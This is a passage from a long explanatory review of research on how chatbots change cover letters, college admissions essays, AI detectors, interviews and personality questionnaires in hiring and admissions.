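| Closing | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.50 |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.45 |
| Motivation | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.38 |
| Experience | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.29 |

Weak letters improved most here too. Grades rose by 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom of the range and by less near the top. Letters by students with ChatGPT also had 39% fewer errors per word. But they used longer words and were harder to read by a standard formula, which may be why recruiters didn't find them clearly better written.

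Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that ChatGPT had no significant effect on the recruiters' willingness to invite a student to an interview. They attribute this to ChatGPT improving the routine parts of the letter, while recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students asked for text on motivation in 73% of the saved conversations. But a chatbot can't include a student's own reasons for wanting to work for Philips unless she provides them, and many students probably had no very specific reason.

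The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. The intervals in the table overlap so much that motivation may have improved as much as the closing did. The interview result is even less certain. The best estimate is that ChatGPT raised a student's odds of a better interview rating by 28%, with a confidence interval from about a quarter lower to more than double. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did not affect the matching of students to firms, a much stronger claim than this evidence supports. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which writes much worse than the chatbots students use now.

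### Recruiters who know about the AI

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues hired 401 human resources workers to grade some of the students' letters. Each read five of twelve letters, half of them from students who had ChatGPT. The researchers told one group of graders nothing about AI. They told a second group that some letters had been written with ChatGPT's help and asked them to guess which. They told a third group which letters those were.

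The guesses were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have done somewhat better, but they could compare dozens of bids for the same job, many of them written with the same tool. The recruiters had only five letters to compare, and the students had an hour to work on each one.

Recruiters who knew which letters students had written without ChatGPT graded the best of those letters about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and were more willing to invite their writers to an interview, than recruiters who knew only that some letters in the pile involved ChatGPT. Knowing which letters had ChatGPT's help did not lead recruiters to mark those letters down.

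Abbas Nejad and colleagues interpret this as a reward for good unaided writing. But recruiters who had heard nothing about AI graded the same letters nearly as highly as recruiters who knew the letters were unaided. Suspicion of AI use may instead have lowered the grades of good letters, which recovered when recruiters knew that no AI was involved. The evidence for either interpretation is thin because the set contained only two strong letters written without ChatGPT.

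Abbas Nejad and colleagues also estimated the economic loss that AI-assisted letters might cause. In their model, the best firms hire the graduates who seem best, and AI narrows the apparent differences between them. A student who would seem one grade point ahead without AI seems only 0.61 ahead with it. Firms can't tell who used AI, so they put some people in the wrong jobs. The loss reaches 0.8% of the total value of the matches when about 80% of applicants use AI, and is about half that when half of them do. If everyone uses AI and it adds no noise of its own, the loss disappears because firms can rescale all the letters. The model can't produce a gain because it does not allow AI to make anyone's real ability clearer.

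### Why the results differ

The most favourable results come from the mildest form of help. The grammar software removed one error in 20 and left the facts of a résumé unchanged. Correcting an applicant's spelling does not make it harder for an employer to tell whether she can use Photoshop, for example. The AI Bid Writer replaced the part of the application that used to require reading the job post, which makes it much harder to tell whether an applicant has thought about the employer's project.

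The applicants also differed in how much they needed help. More than 80% of the people in Wiles and colleagues' experiment lived in countries where English is not the native language. According to Abbas Nejad and colleagues' comparison, participants in that experiment made about eight errors per 100 words without help, while the Dutch students, who had all taken degrees taught in English, made fewer than three. Correcting errors can reveal an applicant's ability only if the errors were hiding it. Similarly, in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, AI made judgments more accurate only for writers from non-English-speaking countries.

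Employers had also come to expect AI help. In 2021 few would have suspected that software had improved a résumé, so they took good writing to be the applicant's own. By the time of the Dutch experiments, recruiters believed that 61% of applicants used LLMs. Writing help benefits an applicant most when employers don't expect it, so the 8% gain in hires might not have lasted once they did.

Wiles and colleagues gave the software to half of the newcomers in a market full of established workers. Some of the extra jobs these newcomers got might otherwise have gone to people without it, but the experiment couldn't measure this. The researchers argue that this trade-off would be worthwhile because newcomers find it so hard to get a first job. If every applicant had the same help, much of the advantage would presumably disappear, even if employers found all the résumés easier to read.

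Galdin and Silbert suggest that, in general, LLMs improve communication when the writer wants to inform and damage it when the writer wants to persuade. Most applicants want to persuade, especially when dozens of others are applying for the same job. But in a less crowded market, where workers can be choosy, an LLM could help them explain what kind of work they want, and employers would then have less reason to distrust a well-written letter.

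Wiles and colleagues predicted that writing software would probably "ruin" writing as a signal of ability, even if writing had once been such a signal. The evidence from Freelancer.com mostly supports this prediction, at least for short letters. To find out how much this hurts employers, researchers would have to compare the later work of people hired with and without LLM-written letters, which none of these four studies did.

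## Admissions essays grow more alike, and readers mark down suspected AI

Colleges already have an applicant's grades and test scores, and they ask for an essay partly to learn how she differs from applicants with similar records. AI can therefore make essays less useful in two ways. Compression makes it harder to see which essays are better. Homogenization, in which essays become more alike in wording, structure or ideas, makes it harder to tell applicants apart.

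Some readers noticed early that essays were growing more alike. Will Geiger had read about 10,000 application essays before ChatGPT was released, according to The Hechinger Report. Soon after the release, he began to see more rigid five-paragraph essays, more essays written as letters, and the same examples and words from different students. One reader's impressions aren't enough to establish how common this was, so researchers have tried to measure it.

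### Measuring wording and ideas

The simplest measures of how varied or alike essays are rely on word counts. A 600-word essay that uses 300 different words has a type-token ratio of 0.5, and a higher ratio means a more varied vocabulary. Researchers can compare the wording of two essays by calculating the cosine similarity of their word counts, as résumé software does.

Word counts can miss similarities between essays that express the same idea in different words. One applicant might write that cooking with her grandmother taught her patience, and another that long hours beside his abuela's stove instilled perseverance. Embeddings can detect this similarity because they capture meaning rather than exact words. Researchers can use them to measure how far apart the sentences of one essay are in meaning, or how far a whole essay is from all the others. But two essays about a grandmother's kitchen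 may look similar by these measures while revealing very different people.

An early experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), had one group write essays alone, a second write with the language model GPT-3, and a third write with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Each group produced 100 essays on ten topics. The InstructGPT essays were more alike in wording and main points than the unaided ones, while the GPT-3 essays were about as varied as the unaided ones. The loss of variety may therefore come from the feedback training that makes a model helpful, which today's chatbots have also had.

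### Varied words, similar ideas

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, is the largest study of real essays and compares personal statements by 372,793 US college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Vocabulary became more varied after the release, but the sentences within each essay became closer in meaning, and the essays became more like one another.

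When people write without AI, those who use more varied words also tend to express more varied ideas. Moon and colleagues found that this link is weaker or even reversed in LLM writing. Admissions officers therefore have less reason than before to treat a rich vocabulary as a sign of original thinking. Raters in the study still judged the later essays more creative, mainly because of their wording, even when they considered many essays together.

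Other things also changed between the two periods. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, which may have changed what applicants wrote about. The researchers therefore also ran controlled experiments. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, participants uploaded essays from before ChatGPT and had AI revise them or write new ones. Both kinds of AI essay had more varied words and less varied ideas, but the revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones.

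Adam Green, one of the researchers, told Design Observer (2026) that "suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar". That probably overstates the change. In a sample this big, even a shift too small for a reader to notice would be statistically significant. The direction of the change is more certain, because a meta-analysis reported by PsyPost also found that AI use makes people's ideas, designs and creative texts more alike. An earlier version of the admissions study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, found especially large shifts among racial and linguistic minority applicants.

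### Better alone, less useful in a pile

An essay can improve while adding less to what a reader learns from all the essays together. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a separate study of 2,200 admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and the model's settings did not solve the problem. The paper also describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar ones to different people.

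An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose every AI essay contains four ideas drawn at random from the same 20, and every human essay contains only three, drawn from 200. The table shows how many different ideas a reader can expect to find.

| Essays read | Different ideas in AI essays | Different ideas in human essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 50 | 20 | 106 |

A single AI essay is richer than a single human one. After 50 AI essays, though, a reader has seen all 20 ideas they contain, and the next essay can only recombine them. A reader learns little about any one applicant from an idea that appears in nearly every essay.

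An individual applicant has little reason to keep essays from growing more alike. She can't see other people's drafts, and AI coaching really has improved her own. If she writes without it, her essay will be weaker and the pool of essays only slightly more varied.

### Whose writing does AI imitate?

Giving LLMs details about the applicant barely helped them produce more varied essays, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025) in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*. The study compared about 30,000 real essays from applicants to a selective university with essays from eight LLMs. The models received either the essay question alone or the question with details such as the applicant's sex, race and location. The two kinds of AI essay were more similar to each other than to the human essays.

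*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) examined whose writing LLM essays resemble. The researchers trained classifiers to guess applicants' backgrounds from their essays, then ran the classifiers on essays by several LLMs. Depending on the LLM, the classifiers attributed 60% to 95% of the essays to private school students, although 85% of the real applicants had attended public high schools. They also attributed 74% to 90% to students with college-educated parents, compared with about half of the real applicants. However, some of the LLMs wrote more like students with below-average grades.

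These tests probably exaggerate the problem for someone who uses a chatbot carefully. A list of demographic facts contains almost nothing about a person's life, whereas a real applicant can supply a draft, an anecdote or samples of her own writing. In *Öğrenciler, Başvurularda Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Devam Ediyor*, a Turkish report on US admissions, Kalaycı (2026) quotes admissions consultant Sophie Sajnani as saying that students already train chatbots to match their style. This might make their wording more distinctive, but the chatbot could still suggest the same lesson for all their essays.

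### AI use among poorer applicants

Students who can't afford a consultant have the most to gain from a free chatbot. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) used 81,663 applications to a selective US engineering school from 2019–20 to 2023–24 to study how these students used AI and whether they got in. They treated an application fee waiver, which requires documented financial need, as a sign of low income.

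By the last year, essays from applicants with and without waivers had become much more alike in average word length and vocabulary, and so had essays from admitted and rejected applicants. This is weaker evidence that essays are growing alike than Moon and colleagues' results, because two groups can have the same average while the essays within each still vary. Some of the convergence also happened before ChatGPT.

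Lee and colleagues then estimated how much of each essay looked machine-written by comparing its wording with that of older human essays and essays by GPT-4o. The average in 2023–24 was about 10% for applicants with waivers and 8% for the others. But essays from before ChatGPT scored 3% to 5%, so much of the 2023–24 estimates is probably error. The difference between the groups is more credible, since both had similar scores before ChatGPT.

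Higher scores went with lower chances of admission, especially for poorer applicants. With grades, test scores and other background held fixed, the odds of admission at a score of 13%, Lee and colleagues' threshold for heavy use, were about 22% lower than at a score of 0 for applicants with waivers and 11% lower for the others. The gap between the two groups is smaller in percentage points, because only 12% of applicants with waivers were admitted or waitlisted, compared with 26% of the others. Those rates would fall by about 2.5 percentage points for applicants with waivers and 2.3 for the others.

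The gap between the groups' admission rates also widened by 3.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and Lee and colleagues suggest that AI use helps explain this. Their coefficients imply that it explains less than one point of the increase, even if AI use caused the whole association. The Supreme Court ruling and the after-effects of the pandemic may explain more. Lee and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause. The study also doesn't show whether readers suspected AI or just found the essays weaker.

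### AI essays at a policy school

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses data from 7,462 applications to a competitive US master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. The data include the transcripts, résumés and recommendation letters that admissions staff had seen. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, and from 2023 applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

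The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted those it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The share of applicants with at least one such essay rose from 22% in 2023 to 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025 it was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. But only 29% of all essays that year were classed as mainly AI-written, so most applicants didn't rely mainly on AI for every essay.

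AI use was about equally common among applicants with low, medium and high GRE verbal scores. Evaluators can therefore infer little about an applicant's verbal ability from the fact that she used AI.

To measure quality, Isley and colleagues had an LLM grade every essay on seven dimensions, from grammar to evidence of leadership. They weighted the grades to match the judgments of five admissions officers who had rated a sample of essays. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings.

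After ChatGPT's release, essays improved sharply in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025, these gains were roughly twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Substance, such as answering the question or showing a commitment to public service, improved much less, and some of that improvement began before ChatGPT. None of the seven grades measured similarity between essays, so the essays could have become more alike even as they improved individually.

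### The cost in admission chances

Although AI users' essays were better, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission in the 2023 and 2024 cycles. AI users differed from other applicants in many ways, so Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 characteristics using double machine learning. One model predicted each applicant's chance of admission from their file, and another predicted how many AI-written essays they submitted. The researchers then tested whether applicants who submitted more AI-written essays than predicted were admitted less often than predicted.

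After this adjustment, the difference fell to 1.5 points per AI essay, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.7. AI users submitted 2.3 such essays on average, so a typical user's chances were about 3.5 points lower. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the difference rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical user.

The 1.5-point figure is the net result of using AI, including any benefit from better writing. The 2.6-point figure compares AI and human essays of equal quality, so it should be closer to a penalty for AI itself. But it is harder to interpret, because an applicant whose AI essay is only as good as an unaided one may have had less to say, and readers may have noticed this elsewhere in her application.

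Both estimates could also reflect differences that the researchers didn't measure. The adjustment removed four-fifths of the 7.7-point difference, so adjusting for a few more relevant facts might remove much of the rest. An LLM grading essays on five-point scales could easily miss vagueness that bores an admissions officer. A second detector, Pangram, gave similar results, so they are less likely to depend on GPTZero's particular errors. The study still covers only one programme, which had banned AI. A college that allows AI might see more of it and penalise it less.

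The programme didn't run essays through a detector or systematically enforce its ban on AI, so any penalty for using it had to come from individual readers.

### Can admissions officers recognise AI?

Isley and colleagues asked five of the programme's staff to judge up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The researchers chose the two halves from applicants with similar records. The staff rated each essay's quality and the likelihood that AI had written it, both on six-point scales.

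The staff's suspicion ratings had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70, meaning a randomly chosen AI essay would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 70% of the time, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The staff did clearly better than the recruiters who could not spot AI-assisted cover letters, but they still made many mistakes. One of the five staff members gave almost every essay the same rating.

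Staff were right about 68% of the time when they thought an essay was more likely to be AI-written, and about 70% of the time when they thought it was more likely to be human-written. These figures imply that they suspected roughly 71% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones of being AI-written.

Staff suspicions would be less reliable in a real applicant pool than in the experiment, where half of the essays were AI-written. In the 2025 cycle, 294 of every 1,000 essays were mainly AI-written. If staff suspected essays at the same rates as in the experiment, they would suspect about 210 of these and about 235 of the other 706. More than half of the suspected essays would then not be mainly AI-written, although some of those would contain AI text. This is only a rough guide, because staff probably suspect fewer essays when nobody has asked them to look for AI.

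The staff also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Each step up the suspicion scale went with a rating about 0.11 points lower, or about half a point between "very likely human" and "very likely AI", after adjustment for the LLM's grades and the applicant's record. Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, it made no clear difference whether GPTZero had labelled the essay as AI-written.

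A reader who finds an essay dull might both mark it down and conclude that a machine wrote it, so suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings. Researchers could test this by showing different readers the same essay with randomly assigned authorship labels.

### Penalties for use and for suspicion

If readers mark down essays they suspect of being AI-written, they will penalise applicants who write alone but sound like a chatbot, and miss those who use AI skilfully enough to avoid suspicion. Suppose suspicion accounts for the entire 2.6-point difference between AI users and non-users, and staff suspect 71% of AI essays and 33% of human ones. Because that gap in suspicion is only 38 percentage points, being suspected would have to lower an applicant's chances by about 6.8 points (2.6 ÷ 0.38), whether or not the applicant used AI. A moderate average penalty for AI users could therefore mean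 a large one for honest applicants whom readers wrongly suspect.

Nobody has good evidence on who these applicants are. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which admissions readers distrusted polished essays that seemed inconsistent with the rest of an application. If readers expect less polish from a student at a poor school, she may attract suspicion by writing well. A wealthier student could submit an equally polished essay, written with a paid consultant's help, without it seeming out of place.

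Marking down essays that seem AI-written also rewards applicants who disguise their use of AI. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income applicants, reports in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026) that students want to learn how AI writes so that they can avoid sounding like it. Kate Gilbertson, an application editor quoted by Kalaycı, regards small mistakes as a sign that a 17-year-old wrote the essay, but an applicant who knows this can ask a chatbot to add some.

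But if a college bans AI, not penalizing its use would be unfair to applicants who obey. The difference between Isley and colleagues' two estimates suggests that better writing is worth about one percentage point per essay, which applicants who broke the ban would then gain. A public policy school might also reasonably care whether applicants sign false statements, but it would need a more accurate way to identify those who do than its readers' intuition.

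### How accurate are AI detectors now?

The most quoted evidence against AI detectors is out of date. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% as AI. Many detectors at the time looked for predictable wording, which is common among people writing in a second language. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still cites the figure as evidence that detectors fail.

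Newer detectors do much better. Isley and colleagues could measure false alarms because almost no applicants in the 2020 to 2022 cycles could have used ChatGPT. The table gives the range of false alarm rates over those three years, then the share of applicants flagged in 2025.

| Detector and labels counted | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged | Applicants flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
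| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 76% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 46% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63% |

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that international applicants, or those who had taken an English language test, were wrongly flagged more often. This is good evidence that the 2023 bias no longer applies to the best detectors, at least for applicants to graduate school. It doesn't show that the cheaper detectors a college might use instead are free of that bias.

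The strict settings are clearly safer, because even a small error rate per essay adds up when each applicant submits several. With the "mixed" label included, Pangram would have wrongly flagged up to one applicant in eight. When Isley and colleagues removed headings, essay questions and other stray text, the labels on 865 essays, more than 2% of the total, changed from AI to not AI. An office that runs detectors on untidy files could make many more mistakes than the table shows.

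The low false-alarm rates come from essays written before ChatGPT. If people who read a lot of AI text have begun to write like it, false alarms may be more common now. The researchers also couldn't measure how many AI essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know who had used AI. The low rates are reassuring for honest applicants, but they don't show that the detectors catch most AI essays.

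*Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reports that many universities have stopped using detectors for coursework. *Detectors Out* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes Yale and Cornell among the sceptics and describes why Washington State University cancelled its contract. The university's detector checked almost 150,000 assignments in one term. Assuming a 1% error rate, the university estimated that nearly 1,500 were falsely flagged. At the error rates of 0.1% to 0.3% in the first row of the table, there would have been roughly 150 to 450 false flags.

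Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Students accused of cheating on coursework can defend themselves at a hearing, but rejected applicants usually don't learn that anyone suspected them, so they can't show their drafts or explain how they wrote their essays. Colleges therefore have more reason to avoid false alarms in admissions, even though they are less likely to hear about them.

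### What the rules say in 2026

US applicants face conflicting rules. According to Anderson, the Common App, an application form shared by many colleges, treats AI-generated content as fraud. Boston University lets applicants use AI to support their original ideas, while some colleges allow proofreading tools. Villanova University sets an essay question about AI. The University of Pennsylvania doesn't ban AI but asks applicants to retain ownership of their work, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Admissions releases AI guidelines for undergraduate application cycle* (2026). Kalaycı adds that Penn does ban AI in recommendation letters from teachers and counsellors.

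An applicant usually sends the same main Common App essay to every college on her list, so she has to follow the strictest college's AI rule or risk breaking it. Often she won't find a clear rule. Isley and colleagues note that few universities have formal guidelines on AI in applications, and Anderson says that colleges rarely disclose how they detect it. Students with a well-informed counsellor can get advice about what each college will tolerate. Others have to guess, and a cautious student may avoid even help that the college allows.

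Some colleges use AI to evaluate essays but expect applicants not to use it to write them, and Kalaycı reports that students ask why they shouldn't. Ashley Pallie, the admissions dean at the California Institute of Technology, thinks people should read what applicants write, but she expects essays to matter less in future. Tulane University has stopped requiring its "Why Tulane?" essay, partly because of concerns about AI. The policy master's programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing Isley and colleagues' results.

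## AI help during interviews and assessments

An employer who no longer trusts letters can interview applicants or set them a task. AI can help applicants with these too, and how much the employer still learns depends on when the help comes. A candidate who practises with a chatbot the night before still has to answer alone, unlike one who reads out a chatbot's words during the interview.

### Rehearsal

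Suppose the graduate who applied to the medical equipment distributor gets an interview. The evening before, she asks a chatbot to play the interviewer. It asks about a time she worked with unreliable data, tells her that she never explained how she corrected the stock figures, and asks again. The next day she has to remember the episode, pick out the relevant parts and explain them under pressure. The interviewer is still measuring her experience and her ability to talk about it, probably more accurately than if she hadn't practised. In the public safety study, this kind of coaching by people was associated with better prediction.

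Applicants fairly commonly use AI to rehearse for interviews. According to NACE, 63.8% of US graduating seniors in the class of 2025 who used AI in their job search prepared for interviews with it, or about 21% of all seniors. In a UK survey of more than 4,000 students and graduates by the careers service Prospects at Jisc, 29% had used AI to prepare or practise (FE News, *1 in 10 Graduates Changing Careers due to the Threat of AI*).

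The quality of the coaching is less clear. *Conversate* (2024) describes an LLM-based system that simulates an interview and then discusses the user's answers with them. Users liked it, but the researchers had not yet asked expert interviewers to assess it. They suggest that experts judge its follow-up questions, ratings and feedback separately. That seems sensible, because a nervous applicant can't easily tell good advice from bad advice that sounds confident.

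Rehearsal can also turn into scripting. Jodie Fodden, a recent graduate quoted by FE News, used AI to draft answers to likely interview questions and to design a presentation for the employer. An interviewer who asks one of those questions hears an answer partly written by AI, and learns more from a question Fodden didn't expect.

### Scripts for recorded interviews

In a recorded interview, candidates film their answers to set questions, with no interviewer present to ask for more detail. If they have time to prepare, they can ask a chatbot for an answer and read it out. The employer can still judge how they speak, but not whether they could have thought of the answer themselves.

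An invented example shows how much AI help could reduce an interview's predictive validity. Suppose the interview rating gives equal weight to content and delivery, which are unrelated. Without AI, content has a correlation of 0.5 with later job performance and delivery has a correlation of 0.1, so the rating has a predictive validity of 0.42. If all candidates read out equally good scripts, only their delivery differs, and validity falls to 0.10. If a random half of candidates read out such scripts, and the scripts are one standard deviation better than the average unaided answer, validity is about 0.26. The employer can't correct for this the way he could subtract an equal boost from every letter, because the scripts have replaced the candidates' own answers.

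*Gen AI & Interviews*, by the recruitment company PeopleScout, reports that the company's year-on-year assessment data showed little evidence of disruption after free tools such as ChatGPT appeared. This is only mildly reassuring, because PeopleScout has an interest in the reputation of online interviews, and the overall pattern of scores could stay the same even if different people were getting the high ones.

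Recorded interviews have another weakness when software rates them. University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes research in which job seekers often exaggerated when they knew that AI would evaluate them, and the AI rating systems couldn't detect it. Employers who automate the rating may therefore encourage exaggeration and be less likely to notice it.

Whether a script counts as cheating depends partly on how cheating is defined. *Do Cheaters Prosper?* (2025), a white paper from HireVue, which sells recorded interviews, defines it as dishonest or deceptive action to misrepresent or embellish a candidate's abilities or potential. Its examples include using ChatGPT to modify or invent an answer. But a candidate who has a chatbot shorten a true, rambling story to ninety seconds hardly misrepresents herself, unless the employer wants to know how well she explains things.

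### Live prompting

Some apps transcribe the interviewer's questions during a video call and produce answers within seconds for the candidate to read, as Built In's Jeff Rumage explains. If she reads everything, the interviewer is mostly measuring how well she reads aloud. Unlike a memorised script, the app can also respond to follow-up questions. But it has only the details she has given it about her life, so the rest of what it produces about her has to be general or made up.

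In *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?*, Rumage (2026) describes an interview conducted by Cristina Flaschen, the founder of the software company Pandium. The candidate couldn't elaborate on his own résumé, including a company he had supposedly co-founded. Then Flaschen noticed AI-generated text reflected in his glasses. Greg Yang, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, also caught a candidate using Claude and called it "way too obvious", according to Fortune (2024). Interviewers can only describe the candidates they caught, so these stories are weak evidence of how well most users hide their use of AI.

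An early experiment suggests that interviewers who aren't looking for AI can easily miss it. Interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews, had candidates use ChatGPT in coding interviews. Some got standard problems copied from LeetCode, a practice site, while others got modified or entirely new ones. *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams* reports that 73% of candidates with the copied problems passed, and that no interviewer caught anyone. The company had told the interviewers it was studying how predictable their decisions were, so they had no particular reason to suspect cheating. Interviewers today are more suspicious, but current models are also much better at problems they haven't seen before, so writing new questions probably protects an employer less than it did then.

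Suspicion can also harm honest candidates. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, ends an interview when his agency detects unauthorised AI help. He listens for delays, filler phrases and very formal language. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) rightly points out that people also pause and speak formally without AI. Nobody has good measurements of interviewers' error rates, but if few candidates use live help, false suspicions could outnumber correct ones by more than they do with admissions essays. For example, if 3% of candidates use it, an interviewer who suspects 70% of users and 10% of the others would suspect about two users and ten honest candidates in every 100.

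According to Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, 90% of recruiters in one study admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI. This figure doesn't show how many candidates lose out, because a recruiter who has done this only once would count towards it.

### Questionnaires about oneself

Personality questionnaires are especially vulnerable to faking because they rely only on what candidates say about themselves. If a candidate agrees with "I take on extra work", the employer can't check whether it's true, and anyone can see which answer the employer prefers. A chatbot can also work out from the job post which traits the employer wants, so faking well no longer takes much thought.

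Phillips and Robie ran some of the earliest experiments on this, reported in *Can a computer outfake a human?* and a follow-up study. They gave language models job descriptions, told them to answer personality questions as an ideal candidate would, and compared their answers with those of people who were also trying to fake. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe, summarises the results. The models' profiles were generally more desirable and better matched to the job. GPT models outscored students in several comparisons on traits such as conscientiousness, which often predicts job success. The models did less well on integrity, and their answers fitted the job less closely when the researchers reset them before each question.

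A later study had less clear results. Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised its scores somewhat but didn't consistently beat the adults. The results may differ from the earlier ones because working adults know better than students what employers want. Repeated runs of one model also differ from real applicants, who write their own instructions and can mix the chatbot's answers with their own.

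Employers have reason to worry even if ChatGPT only matches a competent human faker, since it makes that skill available to everyone. These experiments show that AI can change the scores, but they can't show how much worse the scores would predict job performance, because none of the participants went on to do the job.

All of these results come from older models, and today's should be better at matching answers to a job. They may also make candidates look better without being asked to. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes research in which models shifted towards more likable answers after a few questions of a personality survey. *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) reports that other researchers could measure and change the apparent personality of 18 models. A questionnaire that a chatbot fills in may therefore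 reflect the model or its instructions more than the applicant.

Forced-choice questionnaires are harder to fake. The candidate sees several statements and marks which is most and which is least like her. "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm when plans change" both sound good, so a candidate choosing between them has to guess which the employer values more. Phillips and Robie found that this format was generally harder for both people and models to fake. However, a better model given a detailed job post can probably predict the employer's preference more accurately, and Hogrefe expects future models to handle complex formats better.

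Employers could instead try to catch fakers, but the traditional checks are weak. One check uses statements that seem too good to be true, such as "I have never stolen anything", to flag people who agree with them. Some honest people do agree, and conscientious people tend to score higher on such checks. Adjusting personality scores for the answers often fails to improve predictions and sometimes makes them worse. Another check flags candidates who claim to know people or places that don't exist. Cleverer candidates tend to make slightly more of these claims, so employers who rely on this check may reject some people they want. Robie and colleagues conclude that both checks have clear limits against ChatGPT.

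### Hypothetical situations

Hypothetical questions, such as "What would you do if a colleague kept missing deadlines?", are nearly as exposed to AI help as questions about personality. Candidates can answer without ever having had such a colleague, and a chatbot can suggest a tactful plan in seconds. Situational judgment tests have the same weakness. Human coaching raised scores on one such test considerably, even though the coached applicants still had to answer by themselves.

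Hogrefe nonetheless lists situational judgment tests among the ways to make faking harder. The best argument for this is that the employer decides which answer is right, and a chatbot may not know which one that is. *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) provides a little evidence for this. Leading models completed a widely used questionnaire for hiring software and algorithm engineers, and their answers differed significantly from the companies' reference answers. That doesn't show that applicants would do better without AI, however. If a company's preferred answers are so particular that a strong model can't guess them, many good engineers may not guess them either.

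Often no one is there to ask a candidate to explain her choice on a situational judgment test. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from the Institute of Student Employers, a UK association, found that 53% of employers had fully automated these tests.

### Questions that depend on real experience

Employers learn more from a question when they can check or explore the answer. The table shows what a chatbot could contribute to the would-be analyst's answers to several kinds of question.

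| Question | What a chatbot can supply | What depends on the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that "I take on extra work"? | The attractive answer | Nothing the employer can check |
| What would you do if the stock figures were wrong? | A sensible plan | Little, unless she has to carry it out |
| Tell me about a time you corrected bad data | A plausible story | A real episode, if the interviewer asks for details |
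| How many hours of overtime did you work last month? | An invented number | A number her employer could confirm |
| Here is a messy spreadsheet. What's wrong with it? | Possibly the whole answer | Her own reasoning, if she has to explain it as she works |

If an applicant says she corrected an error in the stock figures, the interviewer can ask how she discovered it, what she checked first and how her manager reacted. A chatbot could invent the answers, but they would have to fit her résumé, what she said ten minutes earlier and what the manager says if the employer calls. Anyone who was there can answer easily, while invented answers become harder to keep consistent with each new question.

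Dominick Prevete, a recruiter quoted by Rumage, asks machine learning engineers to describe a model they personally put into use, from the business problem to the first time something went wrong. In his experience, AI-written answers make the project sound perfect, while real engineers talk about things breaking at two in the morning. Another recruiter, Marshall Scabet, suspected that a sales candidate's answers were too polished, so he had her role-play responding to a customer's objections. She did badly when she had to use the skill instead of describing it.

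These are recruiters' accounts of their own successes. They have no comparison group, so they don't show how many honest candidates fail the same questions or how many AI users pass. A chatbot could also invent a story about a disaster at two in the morning, so the follow-up questions probably matter more than the original one.

### How often employers meet live AI help

Independent figures come mainly from the UK. ISE (2026) found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in their selection processes, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. Most of it was unauthorised AI use in interviews and online assessments. According to Tech Times UK, 66% of employers reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview and 47% reported AI use in online assessments.

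Candidates report far less of it. In the 2025 Prospects survey, 3% had used AI during interviews and 9% to complete online tests.

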